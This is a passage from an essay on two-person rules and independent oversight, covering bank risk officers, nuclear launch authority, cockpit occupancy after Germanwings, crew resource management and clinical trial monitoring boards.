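The investigators attributed what happened more to a shared goal than to anyone's pay. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions. According to the report, as quoted by SpaceQ, the programme's culture "prioritized provider success over technical rigor". Witnesses believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Separate funding can protect engineers from a manager's anger, but it does less to keep them from sharing the manager's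 goal.

### Risk officers in banks

Banks offer a larger sample, because many have a chief risk officer and they differ in whom that officer reports to. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared American banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had better share returns and returns on equity than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most of the usual measures of good governance, such as having more independent directors, did not predict better results.

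Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, based on factors such as whether the risk officer was a senior executive, how her pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it.

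Neither study shows that moving a reporting line makes a bank safer, because cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and make safer loans. The studies also measured different things. The first is about whether the risk officer can bypass the chief executive, while the second is largely about whether she is important enough for colleagues to listen to her.

### Whether two officials take fewer bribes

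Signatories can also collude without any pressure from above. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, used a standard corruption game and found that pairs of officials who decided together behaved more corruptly than officials who decided alone. The result is surprising because a briber who needs two officials has to pay both and trust both to keep quiet, which ought to make bribery rarer. The pairs' messages showed that the wish to make money tended to prevail in their discussions.

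Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, measured how readily two strangers lie for each other. One person rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second heard the report, then did the same. If the numbers matched, each received that many euros. Honest pairs would match one time in six, but these pairs reported a match about four times in five. That was about one and a half times the rate when one person rolled and reported alone.

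Matches became less common when Weisel and Shalvi changed the payments so that the two people no longer gained equally from a match, which is a reason to take the pay test seriously. Two managers whose bonuses both depend on the same launch are in the same position as the pairs who lied most, even if neither would take a bribe. But the stakes in both experiments were small, and nobody risked prison or their career. A real official may fear that the other will report him, and that fear is much of the reason for requiring two signatories.

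### What an insider knows

Independent signatories usually know less about a project than the people who work on it. In 1986 the engineers who understood the O-rings were Thiokol employees, and senior officials further from the project had received only brief and sometimes misleading reports of the problem. NASA's Johnson Space Center had many safety staff who did not answer to Marshall, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

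An insider may also learn of problems sooner and get a quicker response. A colleague can raise a doubt while a design is still easy to change, whereas an outside reviewer may not see the design until the launch date is fixed. Adams and Ferreira (2007) made a related argument in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A chief executive who expects the board to use information against him will share less of it, so a friendlier board may give better advice.

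This is a good argument for having insiders review a proposal, but a weaker one for letting the proposer's superior control them. Thiokol's engineers knew about the danger and raised it in time, but they had no way to take their objection beyond Mason. An organisation can keep a reviewer among the people she checks and have someone outside the project set her pay, approve any dismissal and hear her if she disagrees. AI companies face the same choice with their safety staff. Such a reviewer will still like her colleagues and want their project to succeed, so for the most dangerous decisions a second signatory should come from outside, with enough time and access to investigate for herself.

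## The nuclear two-person rule and where it stops

The two officers in a missile control centre answer to the same chain of command and have minutes to act, so they would be poor judges of whether to start a war. The American two-person rule still works reasonably well because the officers only have to decide whether the order is genuine.

### Who counts as a second person

The U.S. Air Force calls its version of the rule the two-person concept. It marks some areas as no-lone zones, which nobody may enter alone, and *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) lists who can make up a pair. Both people need safety training, an assignment to the task, and certification from a programme that screens nuclear personnel for reliability. Both must also understand the work well enough to catch a wrong step, so a trustworthy guard who lacks that knowledge doesn't count as the second person. If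 a specialist without these qualifications has to go in to repair something, two qualified people must escort him and be able to tell if he does it wrong.

Some pairs do not count even though both members have clearance. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a pair, and neither can a worker inside the zone and the guard who controls the entrance. Ideally, the second person knows enough about the job to spot sabotage without knowing how to plan it, and the Air Force also excludes anyone with access to a category of secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without authorization.

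A violation depends on the opportunity to tamper, so a team member can briefly step out of sight if there is nothing within reach to tamper with. The team may depart from the rule in an emergency that threatens people or a weapon, but not for an exercise. During some maintenance work, one qualified person may watch a door alone if it has two combination locks and nobody knows both combinations.

The Air Force now expects less of the two-person rule than it once did. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" do anything wrong or unauthorised. The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" to do so, which seems more realistic, since two people in a room can both look away. The rule is also relaxed where there is room for only one person. The Air Force forbids pilots with interim certification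 to fly single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that fully certified pilots may do so.

### How a missile crew launches

The public rules for the Minuteman force, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), outline the checks on a launch. The crew receives an order as a coded message. Both officers must authenticate it with sealed codes from a locked container before they turn their keys to cast their control centre's vote.

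Other crews can add a second vote or stop the first. Normally at least two control centres monitor each missile, each of which can send a command to inhibit a launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must immediately begin to inhibit the launch. If one centre could launch a missile that no other centre could monitor and block, the Air Force must manually lock that missile in a safe position.

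A launch command from a single centre must wait at least 30 minutes, so that the other centres have time to notice it and intervene. If none of them does, their silence seems to replace the second vote that a launch usually needs. In a war, this would presumably let one surviving crew carry out a valid order after an attack had destroyed the rest. In peacetime the other crews are watching, so an unauthorised command is unlikely to go unchallenged. The same default would be reckless in an office, where people often fail to respond because they are away.

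One of the two officers may sleep during a shift unless the container of codes is open, the blast door is unsecured, visitors, with some exceptions, are present, or no other centre is helping to watch the missiles. When one officer is allowed to sleep, the crew relies partly on locks and numbered seals, which two people inspect at every change of crew. The Air Force also assigns only as many people to a weapon system as the work requires, which fits Sagan's warning that every extra guard is another potential insider threat.

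None of these steps involves judging whether a launch is wise. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 who later campaigned for tighter controls, recalled in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that there was "really no latitude to question an order". Adding crews would not supply that judgment, because they all check the same order in the same way. If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, ten crews will all correctly find the order genuine.

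Officers must disobey a clearly illegal order, but few orders are likely to be that clear. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that if he doubted an order's legality and the president insisted on it, he would reply that he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know.

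### The president's single key

The two-person rule does not apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Senior officials would normally join a conference to advise him, and the Pentagon would confirm his identity with codes from a card he carries. But according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the armed forces nor Congress can overrule him. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command.

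The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a check on the armed forces. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces the order to drop atomic bombs on Japan to a general's draft that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved in July 1945, and finds little sign that President Truman took part. Truman claimed the authority that August, and the National Security Council made it policy in 1948. This took the decision away from the generals but did not require a second person to approve the president's order. President Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, but that history "had given him this power."

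Nearly all nuclear states claim to have some form of two-person rule, and many give an important role to a defence minister or the head of the general staff, though War on the Rocks notes that the details are often unclear. The American system puts more weight on speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the warheads landed, so spending five minutes finding an official whose approval was required would use up at least half of that time.

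Officials have sometimes improvised a second check. When President Nixon was drinking heavily during the Watergate scandal, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, instructed commanders to double-check any nuclear order from Nixon, according to War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The same article cites a former submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime. These checks are obstacles to a reckless order, but they depend on who holds the job, and a president could treat them as disobedience.

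### Proposals for a second key

Retaliation leaves so little time that most reformers focus on first use, in which the United States would launch before an enemy had used nuclear weapons. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed that before a first strike, the secretary of defense would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. They developed the idea in *The President and the Bomb* (2018).

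Neither official would certify that the strike was a good idea. The defense secretary's certificate would repeat, at a higher level, the check that the missile crews make. But both officials would have to be told about the order and could argue against it, and an officer who received it without the certificates would have legal grounds to wait. Betts and Waxman think this is much safer than hoping that a general will disobey. The delay could also give the cabinet time to remove an irrational president under the Twenty-fifth Amendment.

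A weakness is that the president can dismiss both officials. He could fire a reluctant defense secretary and turn to a deputy, although this would take time and cause alarm. Another proposal in the Arms Control Association's survey would require the agreement of the vice president and the speaker of the House. They would be more independent, because the president cannot dismiss them and the speaker may belong to the other party, but they would probably be harder to reach and less familiar with the military situation.

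Two approaches were before Congress in 2026. Senator Ed Markey and six colleagues introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which would forbid spending money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The House version had not advanced since it was referred to two committees in January 2025, according to a June 2026 entry on the bill tracker Congress Docket. The *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* is closer to the plan by Betts and Waxman. It would require the defense secretary to certify to congressional leaders, no more than seven days before a first strike, that the order was valid and legal. PolicySoup, another bill tracker, still listed it in committee in September 2026.

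Both bills will very likely lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that few members have signed on to such bills. The public is more sympathetic; in a 2023 survey, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. The war with Iran revived the argument in May 2026, when Slovic and McDermott warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president had many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unwise launch.

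### Speed, deterrence and the constitution

The objection about speed is strong for retaliation, which is why Betts and Waxman exempt it. The objection still has some force when an enemy appears about to launch, because an American strike to prevent the attack would count as first use. Betts and Waxman reply that the United States does not need to strike first, since enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. It is also very hard to tell in a crisis whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself, and a mistaken strike would start the war it was meant to prevent.

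CSIS, a Washington think tank, raises the related objection that a dual-key arrangement could weaken deterrence. An enemy might hope that a cabinet member would refuse, and allies without nuclear weapons might doubt American promises to defend them. The worry is reasonable, but an enemy that acted on this hope would be risking its survival on one official's refusal. The rule would also still let the president retaliate alone against a nuclear attack, and the threat of that retaliation matters most for deterrence.

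The constitutional objection is harder to settle. The Congressional Research Service describes sole authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle thinks it comes largely from policy tradition. Betts and Waxman argue that Congress can set conditions through its powers to declare war and regulate the armed forces, but they doubt that the courts would ever decide the question. A president could avoid the dispute by adopting the certificates in an executive order, but the same president or the next could cancel the order.

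CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of each president's experience, found that most were horrified by the plans for nuclear war, consulted advisers and tried to avoid using the weapons. This is reassuring, but only 14 people have held the power to use them since 1945, and a second key is meant to guard against the rare president who would behave differently. If the second key-holder wrongly blocked a first strike, the United States would still have its conventional forces and its ability to retaliate. Since a wrongly approved first strike could kill millions, the case for requiring a second approval of first use seems strong.

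For retaliation, giving the president more time may work better than requiring more people to approve. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, also wanted to keep others from rushing the president into a decision. Under one proposal that Dumbacher describes, the president would decide during an attack but order the forces to launch only at a set later time, leaving time to cancel if the warning proved false. Dumbacher thinks the armed forces are unlikely to adopt this because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

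### Two governments, two keys

Between 1958 and 1963, Britain and the United States used a two-key system for 60 Thor missiles, which the United States supplied and the Royal Air Force operated. The missiles could reach Moscow from eastern England. The two governments agreed in February 1958 that any launch would be a joint decision. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead, which stayed in American custody. Either government could therefore block a nuclear strike with these missiles by telling its officer not to use his key.

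Unlike the two members of a Minuteman crew, these officers took orders from different governments and could receive contradictory ones. Each key was therefore a political veto as well as a safeguard against a rogue officer. The arrangement could also delay a launch, and the missiles stood above ground and already took about 15 minutes to prepare.

The veto covered only the Thors. Britain could have sent its own bombers without American consent, and the United States could have launched many other weapons without British consent. For the American bombers based in Britain, the British government had a promise of joint decision but no key. When American cruise missiles arrived in 1983, it relied on the same promise. It could have had a key by buying the missiles, but had decided not to. A promise can work as well as a key while the allies agree, but it gives much less protection if they disagree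 in a crisis.

### What happened on B-59

The evidence that Arkhipov refused to approve a nuclear launch on B-59 is thinner than most retellings suggest. It is well established that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and surfaced on 27 October 1962 without firing it. The story of Savitsky's outburst comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, whose account appeared about 40 years later. Orlov recalled that Savitsky ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, then controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. His account describes a captain taking advice, not a vote in which two officers said yes and a third said no. At least one other captain in the flotilla doubted that Savitsky had given the order.

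Arkhipov himself placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced. In a talk in 1997, the year before he died, he described American aircraft that flew low over the submarine, fired past it and dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights. He said the captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived, but realised once he could see again that the shots were not aimed at the submarine.

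It is also unclear whether Savitsky needed the consent of both other officers, although Anderson and many others have written that he did. The surviving captains remembered their instructions about the nuclear torpedoes differently, and the formal orders appear to have required permission from Moscow. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine's brigade and happened to be travelling on B-59. He probably helped to calm Savitsky, and his standing would have made that easier. The incident is therefore better evidence for having a respected colleague present than for a formal veto.

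### Crews that broke the rules

American missile crews have had less dramatic failures. In 2013 the Air Force punished officers in two cases for leaving a blast door open while one of the pair slept. Both officers must stay awake whenever the door is open. An intruder would still have had to get past the guards above ground, so the immediate danger was small. But people can easily stop taking such a rule seriously in a job where almost nothing ever happens.

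A cheating scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was more serious. In January 2014 the Air Force said that 92 of the base's launch officers, almost half, had cheated on a monthly knowledge test or known about the cheating and kept quiet. Some had sent the answers by text message. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to win promotion. The Air Force removed nine commanders in March, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

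The cheating weakened the two-person concept because the second officer is a check only if he knows the procedures, which the tests helped the Air Force verify. Many of the officers may have known their work well enough to pass easily without cheating. But officers who were supposed to report each other's violations had covered for each other, and they all had the same reason to do so.

### Which threats the rule addresses

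The two-person rule is strongest against one person who makes a mistake or turns traitor. If two people conspire, the Air Force has to rely on other barriers. It doesn't allow any individual, or any team that carries or installs the codes, to have a combination of codes that would reveal how to launch a weapon. Other control centres can also block a launch by a rogue crew. Authentication protects against a forged order if the codes are secure.

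The two-person rule does nothing to stop a genuine order that is a terrible mistake. Better-trained, more reliable crews would be more likely to carry out such an order. Only someone who hears the reasons for the order and can refuse it can guard against that danger.

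## Two people in the cockpit

Unlike missile crews, airline pilots have to judge whether an action is sensible as well as whether it is authorised. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and either can question the other's actions. This works only if both pilots are present and the junior one is willing to speak up.

### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' final report, the captain left the cockpit half an hour after take-off. Within thirty seconds the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100. The aircraft descended for ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Lubitz had hidden a severe mental illness, possibly a psychotic depression, from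 his employer.

The captain could not get back into the cockpit. After the hijackings of September 2001, regulators had required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. Normally, someone outside enters a code that sounds a buzzer, and a pilot decides whether to open the door. If the crew fear that the pilots have collapsed, they can enter an emergency code, which sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds. An unconscious pilot cannot answer, so silence is treated as consent and the door unlocks for five seconds.

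A conscious pilot, however, can use a switch to keep the door locked and disable the keypad for five minutes at a time, as often as he likes. This makes sense if a hijacker has forced a flight attendant to reveal the code. Lubitz kept the door locked against the only other pilot, and the cockpit recorder picked up knocking, calls and finally violent blows on the door.

The door also undermined a safeguard in aviation medicine. Doctors may certify a pilot with up to about a 1% chance of becoming incapacitated in a year, assuming that a second pilot would take over. The BEA investigators pointed out that this assumption fails if the second pilot is outside the cockpit or if the first is crashing the aircraft on purpose. For mental disorders that might lead to a deliberate crash, they suggested a limit at least a hundred times stricter, but admitted it might be hard to achieve.

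A lock that always admitted both pilots would be dangerous too. In 2012 a JetBlue captain began to talk incoherently about religion during a flight and then walked out of the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain, and passengers restrained the sick captain after he tried to get back in with his code. The investigators considered fingerprint locks, spare keys and moving the door so that the toilet would be on the cockpit side, but recommended no change to the doors because they thought hijackers were a greater threat than suicidal pilots.

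### Two people at all times

Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). It recommended that airlines reassess the risk of a pilot leaving the cockpit and either keep two authorised people there at all times or find an equivalent safeguard. In practice, a flight attendant usually entered the cockpit when a pilot left to use the toilet. US airlines already did this.

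An attendant in the cockpit can open the door for the other pilot. The French investigators thought another person's presence might also interrupt the narrow, fixed thinking of someone about to commit suicide. But an attendant may not recognise a dangerous act as brief as Lubitz's selection of the fatal altitude, which took only a second. The US Air Force, by contrast, counts someone as a second person only if they understand the task.

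An attendant may also be unable to stop a pilot, since even trained pilots have failed to do so. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the nose down just before landing, and 24 people died because his co-pilot could not pull it up against him. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44.

Pilots' groups disliked the recommendation. In *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), the European Cockpit Association complained that it did not rest on a proper assessment of the threats. EASA's survey on the measure, open from January to March 2016, drew 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the result, the agency also analysed a set of 268 answers that gave more weight to airlines, authorities and trade associations. In this set, 81 respondents considered the measure effective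 and appropriate, and 165 did not, according to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016). The agency warned that the respondents might not be representative. In July 2016 it left the decision to each airline's own risk assessment.

German airlines announced in April 2017 that they would drop the two-person cockpit rule. Their association objected to the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" (Courthouse News, 2017). DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) gives two further reasons: an attendant in the cockpit cannot help passengers in an emergency, and the association counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 but only four pilot suicides. The pilot was alone in the cockpit in two of those four cases, according to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule* (2017).

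The hijacking figures are a poor guide to the risk because most of the hijackings happened before airlines had reinforced doors, and most did not kill everyone on board. The extra risk of attack during a swap should be compared with the risk that the second person removes. An attendant can enter as the pilot leaves, so a well-organised swap need not add any door openings, though each may last longer. In 2015, a German task force under the same association had concluded that the rule increased safety and that airlines could compensate for any new risks. The pilots' and flight attendants' unions had already disagreed at that time.

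### The position in 2026

On 18 May 2026, EASA again recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*. The recommendation is not binding. EU law requires only that a qualified pilot stay at the controls, and a national authority may accept a different arrangement if the airline shows it is equally safe. The recommendation does not cover flights with fewer than two cabin crew or cockpits without a spare seat. The United States, China and Japan require two-person occupancy.

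EASA was mainly concerned about pilots who collapse. In February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and for about ten minutes nobody was in control of the aircraft. EASA also cited airlines' experience as evidence that the rule's risks do not outweigh its benefits. That experience is reassuring about everyday problems, but it is weak evidence about deliberate crashes and attacks through an open door because both are so rare.

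The attendant's duties are to operate the door, avoid distracting the pilot and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. She must not sit in a pilot's seat, and EASA does not expect her to monitor how the pilot flies. Her presence therefore protects against a locked door and an unconscious pilot, but only weakly against a pilot who makes a mistake or intends harm.

A flydubai flight to Israel on 30 September 2026 showed the value of having someone inside the cockpit who can open the door. The co-pilot attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe, according to Emirati investigators quoted in Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026). The wounded captain opened the door, and passengers and crew overpowered the attacker. The Irish Times' *A pilot brawl, then a rapid descent* (2026) reports that a reserve crew on board then landed the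 aircraft.

The attack also exposed a weakness in how the airline chose its co-pilot. Officials quoted in Fortune's *FlyDubai co-pilot used cockpit's crash axe to try seizing control of flight* (2026) said Oman had earlier barred him from flying because of concerns about extremist views. A diplomat said the security checks before flydubai hired him appeared to have looked mainly for criminal convictions.

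### When the junior pilot doubts the captain

Two qualified pilots should be able to catch each other's mistakes, but the junior one may hesitate to challenge the senior. Aviation psychologists call the difference in standing between them the authority gradient.

The standard example is the deadliest accident in aviation, which happened at Tenerife on 27 March 1977. A KLM Boeing 747 was waiting to take off in fog while a Pan Am 747 was still on the same runway. The KLM captain, Jacob van Zanten, was one of the airline's most senior instructors and had recently examined the first officer for his 747 qualification. When van Zanten began to open the throttles, the first officer pointed out that they did not have clearance. Van Zanten stopped and told him to ask for it.

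The controller then gave them a route to follow after take-off, but not permission to take off. Van Zanten started down the runway anyway, and this time the first officer did not object. The flight engineer, who had heard a radio exchange about the Pan Am aircraft, asked whether it was clear of the runway. Van Zanten emphatically said yes and kept going, and the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

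Spanish investigators suggested that van Zanten's prestige had made it hard for his crew to imagine him making such a mistake. The Dutch authorities put more weight on ambiguous radio messages. Both explanations are plausible, and the two problems make each other worse, because a junior pilot who is unsure what the controller meant has more reason to trust an expert captain.

In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The flight engineer warned that another fifteen minutes would leave them very low on fuel. The captain kept preparing for an emergency landing until the engines failed. The plane crashed, and ten people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not responding properly to the fuel state and his crew's warnings. It added that the other two crew members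 had either not grasped how serious the shortage was or not managed to convince him.

### The safety board's 37 accidents

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the safety board examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them. Captains and first officers usually take turns, so if each flew half of all flights, an accident was about four times as likely when the captain was flying. Captains may correct first officers more readily than the reverse, or they may take the controls when the weather is bad or something has already gone wrong. The study could not fully separate these two explanations.

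In 31 of the 37 accidents, a crew member failed to notice or challenge another's error. The study covered only accidents, so it left out flights on which a challenge prevented one. The figure therefore does not measure how often pilots fail to notice or challenge errors across all flights.

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), by the NASA researchers Key Dismukes and Ben Berman, reports on 60 normal airline flights that observers watched from the cockpit. Crews caught fewer than a fifth of the departures from procedure that the observers noted. Most of these departures were minor, and pilots may ignore a trivial slip but speak up about a dangerous one, though a second pilot still misses a great deal.

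### Crew resource management

After the Portland crash, the safety board recommended training captains to involve their crews in decisions and training other crew members to be more assertive. United Airlines introduced a course in 1981, and regulators in many countries later made such training compulsory. The training is now called crew resource management (CRM), and it also covers workload, communication and task sharing.

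One aim of crew resource management is to give junior pilots a way to object without starting a confrontation. When the psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked pilots how they would correct a colleague's error, captains tended to choose commands, while first officers tended to choose hints, which a busy captain can easily miss.

A common remedy is a series of increasingly direct challenges, such as PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A first officer worried about fuel might begin by asking how much the captain expects to have at landing. If that fails, he says they will run out in ten minutes. Next he tells the captain they must turn towards the airport now, and as a last resort he takes control. Many airlines also teach that a pilot who does not respond to two challenges may be incapacitated, so the other pilot has a reason to take over without accusing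 anyone of incompetence.

The evidence that CRM changes behaviour is fairly good. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 studies and found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved more as their instructors wanted. O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. But much of this behaviour was in simulators, where pilots know an instructor is watching. The 2001 review could not establish whether CRM reduced accidents, because accidents are rare and aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control were improving at the same time.

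Pilots also rarely use one of the clearest halt-by-any rules in aviation. At many airlines, either pilot can call for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away), and the other must comply. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit research group, found that crews go around on only about 3% of approaches that fail their airline's stability criteria. Most of the approaches they continue end in safe landings, so both pilots probably come to see the criteria as too strict. A junior pilot who wants to go around then has to overcome a shared habit as well as the captain's authority.

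### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers and airlines have considered flying with fewer pilots, partly to save money. Under one proposal, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. A more ambitious version would have only one pilot on board.

EASA studied both ideas and concluded in 2025 that it could not recommend going ahead without more research and new technology, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the study found no adequate way, with current cockpits, to deal with a lone pilot's incapacitation, fatigue or drowsiness, or with the loss of cross-checking. The study found that nobody has shown one pilot to be as safe as two, which is a weaker claim than that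 one pilot is more dangerous. For passenger flights, it seems right that those who want to remove a safeguard should have to prove that doing so is safe.

The US regulator used to let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, which are smaller jets, under exemptions with conditions attached. It withdrew the exemptions in September 2026, after many operators had broken the conditions and there had been several fatal accidents, according to the German news report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026). The accidents therefore do not show how safe a lone pilot who followed the conditions would be.

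A second pilot may add little to monitoring automation, since two-person crews in experiments missed as many automation failures as people working alone. The benefit is clearer when one pilot falls ill or the workload suddenly rises. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls, and its crew steered with engine power alone, helped by an instructor who was aboard as a passenger. They crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain gave much of the credit to crew resource management (CRM).

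Automation can already take over some of these roles. Systems now on sale can land a small aircraft if its pilot collapses, but it is harder to automate a colleague's role in questioning a descent. On the Germanwings flight, the autopilot flew the descent Lubitz had selected. A warning to pull up sounded for the last 25 seconds, but no system on board could take control from him.

A system with that power could also override a pilot who was right. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Each plane had two pilots, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

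## Monitoring committees and ethics boards in medical research

In medical research, the people who check a study usually take no part in running it. Before a study starts, an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, decides whether the researchers may do it. During many large trials, a separate data and safety monitoring board examines results that the researchers cannot see and advises the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) whether to continue.

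| | Ethics board | Monitoring board |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the study, and at intervals afterwards | During the trial |
| What it sees | The plan, and later mostly data that hide who got which treatment | Results for each treatment group |
| Power | Can block or suspend the study | Usually can only recommend |
| Who appoints it | A hospital, a university or a review company | The sponsor or the trial's steering committee |
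| Who pays | The institution, or the sponsor through fees | The sponsor |

### A veto that works in one direction

American rules require an ethics board to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The board decides by majority vote, so no single member has a veto. One experienced member can approve some minimal-risk studies alone, but only the full board can reject a study.

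Officials of a hospital or university may reject a study that the ethics board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not approved. The Code of Federal Regulations sets this rule for federally supported research in *Review by Institution*, and has the same rule for studies that the FDA regulates. The officials and the board each have a veto, and the more powerful of the two cannot override the other. A similar rule would have let Thiokol's managers cancel a shuttle launch that their engineers supported, but not recommend one over the engineers' objections.

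The rule protects the board's decisions better than it protects its members. The institution appoints the members and can usually replace them without outside approval. A university that earns money from research grants has some reason to prefer members who approve studies.

An ethics board can also halt a study by suspending its approval, and it must review most riskier studies again at least once a year. But it generally sees only blinded data, which don't show who got which treatment. It may learn that 78 patients have died, but not that 56 of them were taking the drug.

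### Tuskegee and the Greenberg report

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The researchers deceived the men about the study's purpose. In 1969 the government asked a panel of doctors whether to end the study, and all but one favoured continuing. It stopped only after a press report in 1972 caused an outcry.

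Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions seeking federal money for research on people to have review boards. Many already had one, because since 1966 the Public Health Service had required committee review of the research it funded. Such review can miss problems, as the 1969 panel did. Its members were doctors who largely shared the researchers' view of the study, so adding more of them would probably have changed nothing. Boards must now include outsiders, which partly remedies this, though the other members can outvote them.

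In 1967 a group of outside advisers, led by the statistician Bernard Greenberg, recommended that the US National Heart Institute use monitoring boards for large trials at many hospitals. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance for sponsors, explains that somebody had to look at the results during a trial to keep patients safe, but the people running the trial could not be fully objective about them. Companies began to use monitoring boards widely in the 1990s.

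### What only the monitoring board knows

One case of a rare blood disorder that drugs are known to cause may be enough to raise concern about a drug in a trial. But one heart attack in an elderly patient is almost no evidence that the drug is harmful, since elderly people have heart attacks anyway. The only way to find out whether the drug is responsible is to compare the rate of heart attacks in patients who received it with the rate in those who didn't.

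An independent statistician prepares that comparison, and the board discusses it in a closed session. The sponsor may attend an open session about matters such as recruitment and missing data. The FDA advises against sharing the results more widely with the groups labeled only "A" and "B", because people can often guess which is which. The board should also see whether the treatment is working, since a side effect that would be unacceptable in a useless drug may be tolerable in one that saves lives.

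Under this arrangement, the monitoring board knows more about the trial's results than the sponsor does. People who approve decisions usually know less than those seeking approval, as with the managers who approved the Challenger launch and depended on what others chose to tell them. A sponsor who doesn't know how the trial is going has little reason to press for a particular recommendation, and can change the trial's design without anyone suspecting that the results influenced the change.

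Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue. The board can also suggest a lower dose, a warning to patients, a pause in recruitment or an end to the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, so the board has less power than it would under a rule that let any one party halt the trial. The sponsor must investigate any safety concern the board raises, and must report it to the FDA if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused serious, unexpected harm. The sponsor also judges whether that possibility exists, so the FDA asks sponsors to pass on every safety recommendation, although the request is not binding.

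The FDA requires a monitoring board only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. It strongly recommends one for other trials in which participants risk death or serious illness. A board may be useless for a very short trial, which could finish before the members meet.

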